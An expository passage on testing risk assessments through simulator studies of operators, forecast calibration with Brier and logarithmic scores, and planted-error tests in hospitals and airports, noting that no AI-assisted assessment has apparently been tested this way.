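Simulators can produce the rare combinations on demand, with a known answer. Engineers could simulate 100 drifting sensors and compare the share that the controller misses with the 25% that the assessors expected. The comparison is less direct for human errors, because being in a simulator can change how operators behave. *Bridging the Simulator Gap*, by Shirley and Smidts, describes operators who become unusually vigilant because they expect an accident, or careless because they know it isn't real. Some look for the accident they expect and ignore other signs. Shirley and Smidts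 tried to measure such effects with 30 student operators in 41 simulator sessions, to demonstrate the method rather than to show how professionals behave. They suggest giving operators a routine maintenance task so that they think less about being in a simulator.

Assessors can also make forecasts that soon prove right or wrong, such as whether a particular valve will need repair by March. An assessor is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the events they rate as 10% likely happen. With 100 forecasts of 10%, anywhere from 4 to 16 events would be consistent with good calibration, so a fair check needs many forecasts.

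The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.2 scores 0.64 if the valve needs repair and 0.04 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The score works badly for rare events. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, saying 1 in 100 adds about 80 times as much to an assessor's average score as saying 1 in 100,000, although the second mistake is more dangerous. The logarithmic score, which is −ln of the probability assigned to what happened, reduces that ratio to about two. With either score, the company would need a very large number of forecasts to tell assessors who make these mistakes apart.

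### Has anyone tested an AI-assisted process?

No plant, utility or regulator appears to have published results from any of the three tests on an AI-assisted risk assessment. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds a similar gap in research on oversight generally, where most work is conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks.

The hospital study comes close to testing whether people catch software errors, because its mammograms carried marks from computer-aided detection software. But Evans and colleagues planted cancers, not errors in the software's advice, and did not report how the marks affected the readers. Airports already plant threats routinely, and some now have software that detects explosives in cabin baggage, though *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* found only a few studies of such aids. An airport could plant explosives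 that the software fails to flag and count how many the screeners still find.
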